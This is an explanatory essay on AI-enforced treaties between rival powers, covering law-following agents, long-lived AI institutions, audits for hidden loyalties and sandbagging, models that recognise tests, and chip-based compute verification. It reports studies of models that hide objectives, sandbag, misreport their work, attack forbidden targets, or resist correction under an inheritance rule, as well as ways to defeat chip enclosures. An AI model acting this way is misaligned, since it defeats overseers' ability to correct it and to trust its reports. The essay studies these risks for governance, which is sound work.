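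Other participants feared that law-following AI would draw attention away from the companies that build it, or doubted that anyone could fairly impose legal duties on an AI system without also granting it rights, such as a right to appeal. These objections are weaker against the treaty version, in which the duties stay with the states and the treaty only limits what their AI agents will do. O'Keefe and colleagues also report that few participants disputed that the threat of later liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human ones. That is a reason to build the limits into the AI agents beforehand, especially when the states share no court.

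### Refusing a breach and punishing one

The agents described so far only withhold their labour. If A found another way to take the 3,000 units, the agents would do nothing to recover them. A different kind of AI system would control hard power and use it against whichever party broke the agreement.

Suppose such an enforcer catches a breach with probability q and then confiscates a fraction f of everything A holds. If A values resources linearly, breaking the deal is worth 10,000 × (1 − qf) units on average, against 7,000 for keeping it, so A keeps the deal only if qf is more than 0.3.

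An enforcer that only returned B's 3,000 units would take 30% of A's holdings (f = 0.3). A would then gain on average by attempting a breach unless the enforcer caught every one, and even with perfect detection A would have nothing to lose by trying. If the enforcer took half of A's holdings, it would have to catch more than 60% of breaches. If it took everything, 30% would be enough, as under the stability condition. An enforcer with good sensors can therefore impose smaller penalties.

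An armed AI enforcer would have to be strong enough to confiscate half the wealth of a party with a decisive lead. Weapons that the blocs handed over before AGI might be obsolete by the time it had to act, so its strength would have to grow with the leading party's, or it would have to control the means of making new weapons. Its mistakes would also be far more dangerous than those of an agent that can only refuse orders. Such an agent would waste some time if it misread the treaty and refused a lawful order, but an armed enforcer that misread the treaty could start a war.

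### Keeping a rule for millions of years

A share of the sunlight in space could stay valuable for longer than any state has existed. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They assume AI systems that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any given person. They mainly argue that such institutions are feasible, and say little about how likely they are. Their argument has three parts, each of which needs further assumptions.

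The institution must first preserve a precise specification of its goal. A written treaty records only a little of what its negotiators meant. They could instead spend months discussing difficult cases with an AI system and then store the whole system. If a dispute arose 500 years later, the parties could start a fresh copy and ask it.

Storing the system without errors is the easy part. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of corruption, an institution that keeps three copies and uses the majority value gets the digit wrong about three times in 10,000. With five copies, it gets the digit wrong about once in 100,000. These rates hold only if the errors are independent. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside, so the institution would also keep copies in many places.

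The institution must pursue its goal faithfully. Instead of relying on people, who have aims of their own, it would use AI systems trained to share that goal. This assumes a solution to alignment, the still unsolved problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version would be enough. The systems need not be smarter than people. They could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban unaligned competitors.

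Even a well-aligned system might change as it learned about the world. The institution could limit this drift by regularly resetting its systems to a tested state and having less experienced copies supervise the others. For an important decision, it could run several copies of the original system, give each the facts in a different order, and check whether they agreed. A very cautious institution could forbid whole lines of inquiry, or even halt technological progress, to keep its values from shifting.

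Finally, the institution must survive attempts to disrupt it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it has uncontested military and economic dominance. Past regimes have fallen to invaders, quarrels over succession and soldiers who stopped obeying. A world institution staffed by loyal AI systems that do not age would face none of these. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that it would have the resources to run one AI watcher for every human, though they think much less surveillance would probably be enough. It would have to prevent others from building weapons that could threaten it and from escaping into space beyond its control. They are less sure that such a centralised system could withstand cyberattacks, and they make an exception for alien civilisations, which might be stronger.

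They regard the preservation and survival arguments as solid and the faithful execution argument as less certain. The assumption of dominance is the most awkward one for A and B. Neither bloc is dominant when they sign, so their enforcer would be dominant only if both blocs, and probably most other military powers, made it so. The argument that slow and expensive AI would be good enough also depends on dominance. An enforcer that was one power among several would need systems that could match A's best, and those are presumably harder to align.

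### One AI built by both sides

Finnveden and colleagues briefly suggest that rival states could create such an enforcer if they can agree on a compromise between their values. The states would jointly design AI systems to uphold the compromise, then give those systems the military means to enforce it. A and B would do this before either was far ahead, and each would hand over its weapons. Even if A later became much richer than B, it would have no army with which to take B's 30%.

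Unlike the American states, rival great powers have never handed over their hard power to a shared authority, partly because they had no institution they could trust with it. A human institution would have its own interests, and its goals could shift with each change of leadership. An AI system could in principle follow the same rules indefinitely, and both sides could test it in thousands of simulated crises before arming it.

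Building the AI system together matters because neither bloc would trust one that the other had made alone. If they trained it jointly, both could check the training data and the computers, and both could keep a copy of the trained system. One bloc might still sabotage the training, for example by planting a hidden loyalty to itself, and inspecting a model's weights is not enough to show how the model will behave. Alternatively, each bloc could have its own AI systems negotiate and police the deal, but this would again raise the question of whom those systems serve.

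Each side can accept an enforcer it isn't certain about, as long as it expects a better outcome from the enforcer than from the race. Forethought's example can be used to calculate how much risk each side would accept. Suppose the enforcer has a chance r of betraying a bloc and leaving it with 1 unit, and the 70/30 deal holds otherwise. With the example's logarithmic values, a bloc with even odds of winning the race prefers the enforcer if r is below about 45%. A bloc with a 90% chance of winning will accept only about 5%, while its rival will accept almost 89%. The favourite will therefore demand far more proof that the enforcer is trustworthy, and the standard that the joint system has to meet will rise as one side pulls ahead.

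Trust in the AI systems might also grow with use. If they ran most of both armies and economies, leaders would already rely on them every day, and handing over the last weapons would be a smaller step than it seems now. Finnveden and colleagues add that the institution wouldn't have to be perfectly stable from the start, since it could begin with arrangements meant to last a few decades and strengthen them later.

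The handover itself is risky because the side that disarms first is vulnerable. Powell's condition suggests doing it in stages, none of which shifts power by more than the parties save by staying at peace. Rapid progress makes this harder because the balance of power would also be shifting for reasons other than the handover.

Some rivals want the same indivisible thing, such as a sacred city. They could still prefer a lottery, weighted by each side's chance of winning a war, to a war with the same odds and far more destruction. The exception is a party that values its rival's suffering for its own sake, because it would want some of the damage that war causes.

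### A bad settlement made permanent

AI systems trained to uphold a treaty would preserve one that banned a religion or fixed a caste system for as long as one that protected free elections. Finnveden and colleagues count institutions with poorly chosen, inflexible values as a possible existential risk, meaning a risk that could permanently ruin humanity's future.

The terms would also reflect who held power when they were signed. Under the 70/30 deal, A and B share everything between them, and countries without comparable weapons have no say. Even the citizens of A and B might get nothing. If the AI systems answered personally to the two leaders, those leaders could split the 10,000 units between themselves. Neither would have any reason to break such a deal, so it would fully satisfy the stability condition. In the past, a ruler who took everything risked a mutiny, but loyal AI soldiers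 would remove that danger as well as the danger that either side would break the treaty.

Finnveden and colleagues note that some permanence might be needed to protect good institutions or to stop someone worse from locking in their values later. They suggest an institution that resists all changes except those made in ways its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A and B could let their enforcer guard only the shares and the weapons, leave law, culture and religion to their citizens, and allow amendments if voters in both blocs approved.

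But any procedure for amending the treaty could also be used to undermine it. Once A was much richer, it could buy votes in B, or use its AI systems to persuade B's citizens to give up part of their 30%. A treaty that expired after fifty years would limit the harm from bad terms, but A could then escape its obligations by waiting.

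## Whether rivals can check and trust such AI systems

Agents that refuse to breach a treaty would reassure B only if B could tell that A's agents really had that limit and would keep it. According to Patell and Guest, B would have to believe that the systems A has declared do uphold the treaty, that nobody has retrained them since B last checked, and that A has no other powerful systems that B doesn't know about. B would also have to believe that A's agents will pass the limit on when they help build the next generation of AI, and that the inventions they help produce won't give A some other way to take B's share.

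A needs only one of these to fail. If B were 90% sure of each, and failures were independent, B would be only 59% sure of all five.

### How well models follow written rules

The closest evidence comes from early measurements of how far AI models comply with the rulebooks that companies train them to follow.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) tested 16 models from six developers. One model wrote 2,360 prompts covering every statement in the rulebooks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and other models judged the answers. Each of these three companies' models also judged its own answers against its company's rules, which should be the easiest test to pass. Anthropic's model scored 82%, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

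Newer models do somewhat better. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's own test of 596 short conversations covering every text-related part of its rulebook, the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%, so the gains seem to have levelled off. The conversations were everyday requests with no attempt to trick the model. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because a trivial lapse of style counts as much as a serious one.

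A government trying to escape a treaty would push an AI system harder than everyday requests do. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested each rule with four prompts that ranged from a direct request to deliberate pressure. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, broke 70.7% of the hard constraints in OpenAI's rulebook at least once. Two Claude models broke 0% and 9.1% of the hard constraints in Anthropic's. The model judging the answers was also a Claude model, which might have biased the scores towards other Claude models, so Rhodes and Singer had models from two other companies score the same answers. The ranking did not change, but one model's overall score varied by as much as 22 points out of 100 depending on the judge. If the treaty required a score of 95%, A and B could each choose a judge that gave the result they wanted.

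The same experiment suggests that ordinary legal drafting would be little use to an agent. Rhodes and Singer kept only rules that an AI system could obey or break in a single response or action. About 68% of the rules in company rulebooks qualified, compared with 32% in laws on AI transparency and 25% in financial conduct rules, because laws mostly bind firms. Treaties similarly bind states, so A and B would have to write out what each agent must refuse to do, as well as what each bloc owes the other.

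Clear rules would also help B check the AI system. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists easier identification of violations as an advantage of rules over cultivated judgement. But a judge can still apply a clear rule badly. Under OpenAI's rulebook, models should handle emergencies with disclaimers and general advice, and Ahmed and colleagues' judges marked down models that explained how to perform CPR, although CPR would have saved the person.

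The harm a small error rate can do depends on the breach. An agent that wrongly accepted one forbidden order in a hundred would do very well in any of these tests. But a ministry that reworded its order a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of getting it accepted at least once, if each attempt were independent. If the agent accepted an order to send home 80% of the collectors' power, B would lose a day's surplus and notice the breach, whereas accepting a single order to disable B's defences might be enough for A to defeat B.

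### Finding an objective that someone has hidden

The failures discussed so far could all be unintentional. B fears even more that A has trained a system to pass every test while secretly serving A.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to measure how well auditors find hidden behaviours. Each model had one of 14 such behaviours and had been trained not to admit it. One was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which is quite close to what B would look for. The auditor was an AI agent that questioned a model at length and then submitted ten guesses. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

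Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, which drew a wide variety of unguarded text from the model, raised this to 58%. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations instead of documents describing it, and had then received the most effective training against confession. On these models, the average success rate across tools was 22%, and no tool improved on conversation by more than about two points. Tools that read a model's internal activity helped with the easier models but slightly hurt with the harder ones. This weakens the case that B would be safe if it could inspect the weights.

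These figures could underestimate or overestimate a state's ability to find hidden objectives. The auditor was a small model working alone, whereas a state would send many specialists. In a 2025 exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams found a hidden objective. But researchers had planted each behaviour with brief extra training, which may leave clearer traces than an objective that A had built in from the start.

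Other methods have done better, but under easier conditions. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes an audit that worked on all seven AuditBench models tried, but these were the seven, out of thirteen, that had plainly shown their hidden behaviour in a preliminary screening. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers isolated three planted objectives in two models, including loyalty to a fictional dessert brand, and could switch them off. They started from transcripts that already showed the objective, which B might never obtain.

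Audits can also wrongly flag honest models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during tests. Another team had 160 hours of work to identify the sandbaggers. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three honest models. After 80 more hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the exercise imitated a developer who sets out to deceive inspectors, as A might.

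Secret loyalties may be the hardest case for outside testing. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that a fixed set of tests never exposed a secret loyalty when auditors didn't know whom it served, and rarely did when they knew. Checking the training data did catch it. B would at least know to test for loyalty to A first, since A is the obvious beneficiary.

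### Models that recognise a test

B can learn from testing an agent only if the agent would behave the same way outside the test. Models can now often distinguish tests from real use, and some mention being tested in their written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment. The model remarked so frequently that it was being tested that the evaluator no longer trusted its own results.

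Experimenters have tried to measure the effect by altering a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to treat a situation as a test. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), inducing test awareness lowered one model's self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%. Suppressing it changed almost nothing, perhaps because the model seldom suspected a test to begin with. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), however, suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

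B therefore cannot discount good results by a fixed amount. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the effect of evaluation awareness on behavior varies in size and even in direction between models, and that what a model learned about evaluations in training may make it behave more safely without ever mentioning a test. Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it is aware of it.

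Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, as Anthropic did in January 2026 with *Petri 2.0*, an update to its automated auditing tool. This is harder for a treaty, because an order to seize another bloc's share of the solar system would be rare, and an agent that received one might reasonably suspect a test. The most realistic test would replay A's real orders with small changes, but that would require showing them to B.

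### Whether the tested system is the one in use

Suppose that B's inspectors are satisfied. A still holds the weights, and Patell and Guest point out that whoever holds them can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse requests. The research they cite dates from 2023 and 2024, but later results are consistent with it. When Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models on a single correct answer to a test question, the hidden ability came back in full. (Models built for an experiment may be easier to change than ones that had developed the habit for reasons of their own.)

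Versions of a model that share a name can behave very differently. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* measured how often models secretly acted against instructions. GPT-5 did so 2.46% of the time, and a "helpful-only" version without the usual safety training did so 28.36% of the time. In one scenario, the model took measurements and reported them to an auditor, and an honest report could lead regulators to close the organisation it worked for. The agents that keep A's accounts of the collectors would be in a similar position. If B tested the ordinary version and A then ran the helpful-only one, B would, at these rates, underestimate how often the agents secretly act against instructions by a factor of more than eleven.

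B does not need to understand a model to know whether it has changed. A computer can reduce the file of weights to a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could record the code when they test the model and check later that it still matches. Chips that can prove which model they are running would allow the same check during everyday use.

However, A and B could not ban all retraining. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the company's rulebook "an evolving document", and Guo and Wolfe expect older models to score lower partly because the rules changed after their training. If A and B amended the treaty, or their tribunal ruled that power spent on new collectors counts towards A's 70%, the agents might need further training. B's inspectors would have to start over after every such update.

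### Systems that nobody declared

Showing that A has no secret data centres is harder than inspecting the ones B knows about. Patell and Guest think B might need to track most of the large stocks of compute in A's territory to rule out secret ones. Nuclear inspectors faced the same difficulty in the 1980s, when Iraq pursued a weapons programme while they were visiting the sites it had declared.

A site large enough to train a leading model from scratch would be hard to hide. But if A can copy the weights of a declared agent, it can retrain the copy to remove its refusals. That takes far less computing than the original training, so easy retraining also makes undeclared systems easier to produce. Monitoring only the largest data centres would miss this retraining.

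How much A had to hide would then depend on the use it had in mind. Replacing the agents that run an army or an economy would take a great many copies and chips, while planning one surprise attack or designing one new weapon might take far fewer.

Private companies make the count harder. *Treaty-Following AI* covers only agents that states deploy and leaves private ones for later work, although companies currently build the most capable systems. Patell and Guest expect rivals to give little weight to whether a system is private or state-run. They note that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. A would therefore have to answer for private systems that its own government might not know about.

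### Passing the commitment on

AI systems already help develop their successors, and after AGI they might do most of that work. A's present agents could be entirely faithful and still build successors that were not. Patell and Guest describe a possible inheritance rule, under which an agent would refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same limits, including this rule. In principle, the limits could then pass from each generation to the next indefinitely.

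Even a small chance of failure at each generation would add up. If each generation of AI systems had a 99% chance of passing the limits on intact, the limits would have about a 60% chance of surviving fifty generations, and an intelligence explosion could produce fifty generations quickly.

Recent experience is not encouraging. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. It was also less likely than its predecessor to leave difficult work unfinished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance pushing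 through obstacles with staying within bounds (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*). OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression.

The UK AI Security Institute had seen a similar trend in earlier models when it gave them simulated hacking tasks with a defined set of permitted targets, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. GPT-5.5 never attacked a forbidden target through its software suppliers, though it was given fewer tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and then took it anyway, because it seemed harmless or because no rule expressly forbade it. An agent that interpreted a treaty this way could easily justify following the ministry's "expansion" order. The institute ran these tests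 without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it cautioned that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

The OpenAI case can be read more hopefully, since the developer noticed the problem before release and withheld the model. It could do this because it wanted the limits to hold and was free to change or withdraw the model. The inheritance rule would restrict that freedom. Patell and Guest note that many researchers think preventing accidents requires the ability to change an AI system's goals, and a commitment that survives every attempt to remove it would suppress that ability.

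Suppose A's agents have learned a mistaken reading of the treaty and refuse to repair collectors because they count repair as expansion. A's engineers want to correct this. Agents firm enough to resist a greedy government may also resist the engineers, because both are asking them to accept what they judge to be a breach. B can't easily tell an honest correction from an attempt to break the treaty either, and will suspect the engineers.

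In a milder design, the agents would refuse to help with such changes but would not obstruct them. The engineers could then fix the mistake by hand, and a government that wanted to remove the treaty could do so the same way. Requiring B's consent to every change would prevent this, but A would then have to wait for its rival's permission to correct an agent that was doing real damage. It seems unlikely that any design could bind A and still let A correct it fully on its own.

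### Inventions that outlive the refusal

Even perfectly faithful agents would produce knowledge that people could use to break the treaty. For example, A's agents might design a cheaper rocket for servicing the collectors, which the treaty permits. Human crews could later load the same rocket with weapons without help from any AI system.

Patell and Guest conclude that a full guarantee would have to cover the agents' own actions and every technology they contribute to. Limits that broad could stop AI from doing much of the science that makes the 10,000 units available. Limiting dangerous abilities instead of relying on refusals has a similar problem, because a system that is good at science in general will probably be good at weapons science. Developers would have to remove the dangerous ability deliberately, and B would then have to judge whether it was gone or only hidden, which Taylor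 and colleagues' auditors mostly got wrong.

If the agents had to give every design to A and B at the same time, neither could surprise the other with a new weapon. This would help less with weapons that favour whoever strikes first.

### Whether checking could be good enough

No human arrangement has met this standard. People sign contracts and states sign treaties without being able to inspect each other's minds, because an imperfect deal is better than none. A and B could likewise accept some risk of betrayal, and they would have options that human negotiators lack. They could train a system together, open their own systems to each other's inspectors, and hold the weights in joint custody so that neither could retrain them alone.

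The experiments give joint training the most support. When A hands over a finished model, B has to search it for anything hidden. B can examine the training data instead if it has watched the training, the check that worked against secret loyalties in Lamerton and Roger's experiments. Joint custody would address the risk that A retrains the model afterward, provided that A had no copy elsewhere.

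Mutual inspection is weaker, but it may not need to be very strong. By Forethought's figures, a bloc with a 50% chance of winning the race would accept a jointly built enforcer with up to a 45% chance of betraying it. Suppose bloc B initially sees a 50% chance that A has planted a hidden loyalty in the enforcer, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the audit catches 22% of such loyalties, the rate on the hardest AuditBench models, B's estimate falls to 44%, just under its 45% limit. If the audit catches 58%, the estimate falls to 30%.

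Inspection can also discourage A from trying to plant a hidden loyalty. Assume that an undetected loyalty would win A all 10,000 units, and that a detected one would end the deal and restart the race at the old odds. With logarithmic values and even odds in the race, A does better by staying honest if B has more than about a 17% chance of finding the loyalty. If A already had a 90% chance of winning the race, it would lose much less when the deal collapsed, and B would need about a 48% chance of finding the loyalty. The worst AuditBench average is enough in the first case but far too low in the second. A leader that valued resources linearly would plant the loyalty unless detection were certain.

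False alarms weaken both calculations. An audit that accused honest and dishonest systems equally often would give B no information and deter nobody, and the first attempt by Taylor and colleagues' auditors was closer to this than to the ideal case. If a wrong accusation could end the agreement, A and B would need a way to repeat a disputed audit with different tools, since tools differ in what they catch. In one AuditBench case, ordinary conversation found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts, while two of the other tools found it in 15.

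Better AI could improve both the inspectors and the systems they inspect, and nobody knows which will improve faster. Each new generation of systems needs its own audit, and if A is pulling ahead, the situation in which B most needs reliable inspection becomes more likely. Joint training also offers no protection against a system that A trains alone. A could build an honest agent with B, pass every inspection, and run a different system at a site B doesn't know about. To rule that out, B would have to know where A's chips are and what they are computing.

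## Rules built into AI chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes security units on AI chips, called flexHEGs, that could prove to outsiders that a computation followed the rules without revealing its details. This would let B check A's compliance even though B cannot station an inspector beside every chip in A's data centres and A would not let inspectors read its training code.

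Treaties often rely on neutral inspectors, but Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find any that all the major powers would trust with this much access. A device with a fully public design might work instead, if none of those powers could tamper with it.

### Inside the unit

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025), who also wrote the earlier stability analysis, describe how engineers might build such a guarantee. A small computer called a guarantee processor would monitor the AI chip, and a secure enclosure would seal both of them in.

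The processor would ideally sit on the path that data and instructions take into and out of the AI chip, so that it could see them without relying on the chip's own reports. It could be part of the network card, which connects the chip to the rest of the data centre. Another manufacturer can replace that card without redesigning the chip, as Amazon already does. Monitoring traffic between chips is important because a single chip in a huge training run may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. The processor could also read the chip's memory, instructions, built-in counters and power draw, so anyone disguising a forbidden run would have to fake all of these consistently.

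The processor could also redo a random sample of the chip's calculations. Petrie and Aarne want a processor about as powerful as one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which could repeat roughly one calculation in 192. If a chip performs about ten large calculations a second, as they guess, then within a minute and a half the processor would have a 99% chance of catching a chip that misreported every calculation.

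A and B would each worry that the other had hidden a backdoor in the processor. They could publish the design and compare it with detailed scans of randomly chosen processors. They could also put three processors from different manufacturers on each chip and act on the output that at least two of them produced. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make one of a pair of processors, with the device locking whenever their outputs differed. They also suggest that one bloc's enclosure could sit inside the other's.

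The enclosure's walls could contain a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties change if anyone cuts it, and a battery could keep the sensors working when the power is off. If the device detected a breach, it would erase the secret key it uses to sign its reports, and it could also destroy the AI chip with a voltage surge. A casing that shows damage is enough if the chips only have to provide proof, because inspectors can find the damage later. But to enforce rules on a party that no longer cares what inspectors find, the AI chip has to stop working before anyone can bypass the processor.

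Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though the effort needed per device is hard to estimate. That effort matters because breaking an agreement would usually take many chips. If a specialist team needed a day for each device, a hundred teams would take almost three years to unlock 100,000 chips. But a software flaw might unlock them all at once, and a thief who wanted a model's weights might have to break into only one.

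### One training run, from request to signed proof

Developers measure the size of a training run by counting its operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Suppose A and B agree that nobody may use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A wants to train a model just under the limit on 100,000 chips.

A user first declares which chips will take part in a run and which of them may send data to which others. Every guarantee processor has a secret key and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the processor's signatures or to send it a message that no other device can read. Each processor looks up the public keys of the chips that its own chip will send data to. (The parties could instead require it to request the keys from an outside body, which could refuse a suspicious cluster.) The processor then generates a random key for the run, sends it to the approved chips,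 and uses it to encrypt everything it sends. Chips that are not on the list cannot read the data, so they cannot join the run. Encrypting the fast links between chips would take roughly 3% of an Nvidia H100's computing power.

Next, A switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory of earlier runs, and all the counts start at zero. Training data then has to come in from outside, and A could cheat by disguising the results of an earlier run as data. The processors therefore record a short code for everything that comes in, which an auditor can later match to data they have inspected. Alternatively, the parties could accept only data whose code had appeared on a public record at least three months earlier. If A tried to reach 10^27 operations through runs that each stayed within the limit, it would need ten runs, and the waits between them would total more than two years.

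When a chip sends data during training, it includes a log of how many operations each chip has contributed so far. The receiving chip adds any new chips to its own log and, for chips already listed, keeps the higher number. Listing each chip separately prevents double counting. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the log gives the correct total of 3,000. With a single running total, the first chip would add 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. For a million chips, the log would take up only about 30 megabytes.

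If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, A's cluster will reach the limit in a little under twelve days. If the parties set up the chips only to report, A can continue past the limit but can no longer prove that the model is within it. If they set up the chips to enforce the limit, the processors will block the operation that would exceed it.

A stops in time and exports the weights with an attestation, a certificate signed by the processors, which confirms that training took fewer than 10^26 operations. B checks the signature with the public key, but doesn't learn the exact count or anything about the training data or the model's design.

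Petrie and Aarne acknowledge in a footnote that the count could omit work that chips never pass on. If a hundred chips each tried to write a useful training example and only the one that succeeded sent it to the others, the log would leave out the work of the other ninety-nine, even though that work had helped to produce a better model.

### What the chips could do for the 70/30 deal

A cap on training compute or model size could keep A and B closer together before AGI, when each still has something to lose from a breakdown. The chips could also prove how much compute each bloc uses, which B would want to know if the deal divided computing power. Petrie and colleagues describe a method in which a data centre's owner adds up signed records of everything its chips have done and compares the total with what they could have done in that time. A's 100,000 chips can perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations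 in a month. If A's records account for 2.2 × 10^26 of these, including idle time, the missing 0.4 × 10^26 is too little for a training run above the limit. Three such months would leave enough unrecorded operations for one, so the records would have to be nearly complete.

The chips could also encrypt a model's weights so that only named, trusted devices could read them. Those devices would run the model only with agreed safeguards in place. They could attest to the weights they were running and block any attempt to alter them. This could ease one of B's worries about treaty-following agents, that A would retrain an agent after B's inspectors had approved it.

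A could use this to hand over part of B's share in advance by loading its best model onto devices in B's territory. B could use the model privately, and A could not take it back. A might be willing because B could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. The model would become outdated, however, and B would depend on A for the next one. Aarne and Petrie consider a rule that would stop A from using any new model before sharing it, but they think this would be hard to build without a trusted third party.

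### What a cap misses

The parties could limit several things, and each limit leaves something out.

| What the parties limit | How they would check it | What gets past the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, data or size of each model | Security units on the chips | Better algorithms; several small models that work together |
| Total chips in data centres | Tracking of chip production and sales | Better algorithms; better use of the same chips |
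| Scores on tests of ability | Tests that the security units run | Models that hide an ability; wider use of permitted models |

Algorithmic progress is the most serious gap in these rules. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed compute limit allows more capable models every year. If the compute required halved each year, a training run of 10^26 operations five years from now would produce a model as capable as a run of 3.2 × 10^27 operations does today.

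If better algorithms helped both blocs equally, the limit would still preserve the balance between them. But AI systems already speed up research on algorithms, and a cap on training leaves each bloc free to run as many copies of its finished models as its chips allow. Aarne and Petrie point out that a bloc with more compute could use it to find better algorithms, train better AI researchers within the same limit, and then find improvements faster still. If that bloc doubled its algorithmic efficiency three times a year and its rival did so twice, then after three years their largest models would still have used the same number of training operations, but the leader's would be equivalent to one its rival trained with eight times as many.

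A cap on the total number of chips would weaken this loop without requiring a security unit. A cap on test scores would address better algorithms directly, but it would need tests that developers could not game. The British exercise, in which auditors misjudged most of the models they examined, suggests that such tests are unlikely to be ready soon.

Some people criticise compute limits in general because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms usually help the largest developers as well, so those developers stay ahead of anyone too small for the limits to reach and can use their lead to build defences. This is somewhat reassuring for a government worried about terrorists, but it doesn't address B's worry about A.

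A could also train several models, each within the limit, and combine them into a larger system. In a "mixture of experts", for example, the system sends each input to the sub-networks that handle it best. The sub-networks exchange little data, so a security unit could not easily detect that the model on its chip was one of several parts. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse as its parts get smaller, and think that limits could still work if the parties account for this when setting them.

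### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, the chips only report what they do, and the other parties retaliate if a report shows a breach or is missing. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce a list of permitted and forbidden computations (the ruleset), regardless of what their owner wants.

A ruleset looks like the stronger commitment because A could not suddenly abandon it. Changing the rules would require other parties' signatures. If A could make its own chips, it could still leave by producing new ones without the unit, but B would have some time to react.

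Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think verification would probably be more stable, because it should keep W, the first defector's chance of winning the race, close to 0.5. Chips that only report wouldn't stop B from using its own chips the same way as soon as it found out that A was cheating. With U = 1.5 and D = 0.1 as before, cheating would then be worth about 0.68 to A, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement.

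Under a ruleset, A can cheat only by finding a way around the controls, and it might work on this in secret for years. Once it succeeded, B's chips would keep enforcing the rules until B found a way around them too. If the delay raised A's chance of winning to 80%, cheating would be worth 1.08 and the agreement would no longer hold. In the worst case, A would find a flaw that freed all its chips at once and then refuse to sign any change to the rules, leaving only B bound by them. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make rulesets unacceptable to many important states.

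This comparison assumes that A has already found a way around the chips, but the chance of that also matters. If it were one in a hundred, a ruleset would almost always hold, however much A would gain by breaking it. An agreement based on verification, by contrast, holds only as long as A thinks cheating isn't worthwhile.

It could also collapse very quickly, because both blocs would own large numbers of unrestricted chips and could begin the most dangerous kinds of training at once. This makes a breach less attractive under the stability condition, but much more dangerous if it happens. If the risk of catastrophe after a breach rose from 10% to 30%, A would need a 95% chance of winning, instead of 74%, for cheating to be worthwhile.

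If A could gain a decisive lead within hours of breaking the rules, B would have no time to respond, and the only useful protection would be a ruleset built into the chips that blocked the forbidden computation. Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025 that such a rapid lead did not currently seem particularly plausible. However, a slower breach could also be decisive if B had already fallen so far behind that A could ignore its response.

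One compromise is what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment. A bloc would place its own chips under a rule for a fixed time, such as three months. It could not remove the rule early, and the other bloc could check that the rule was in place. If both blocs had promised to renew a month before the rule expired, B would learn of a missed renewal by A while A's chips were still under the rule for another month. The blocs could take turns committing a few more chips at a time, so neither would have to commit all its chips first.

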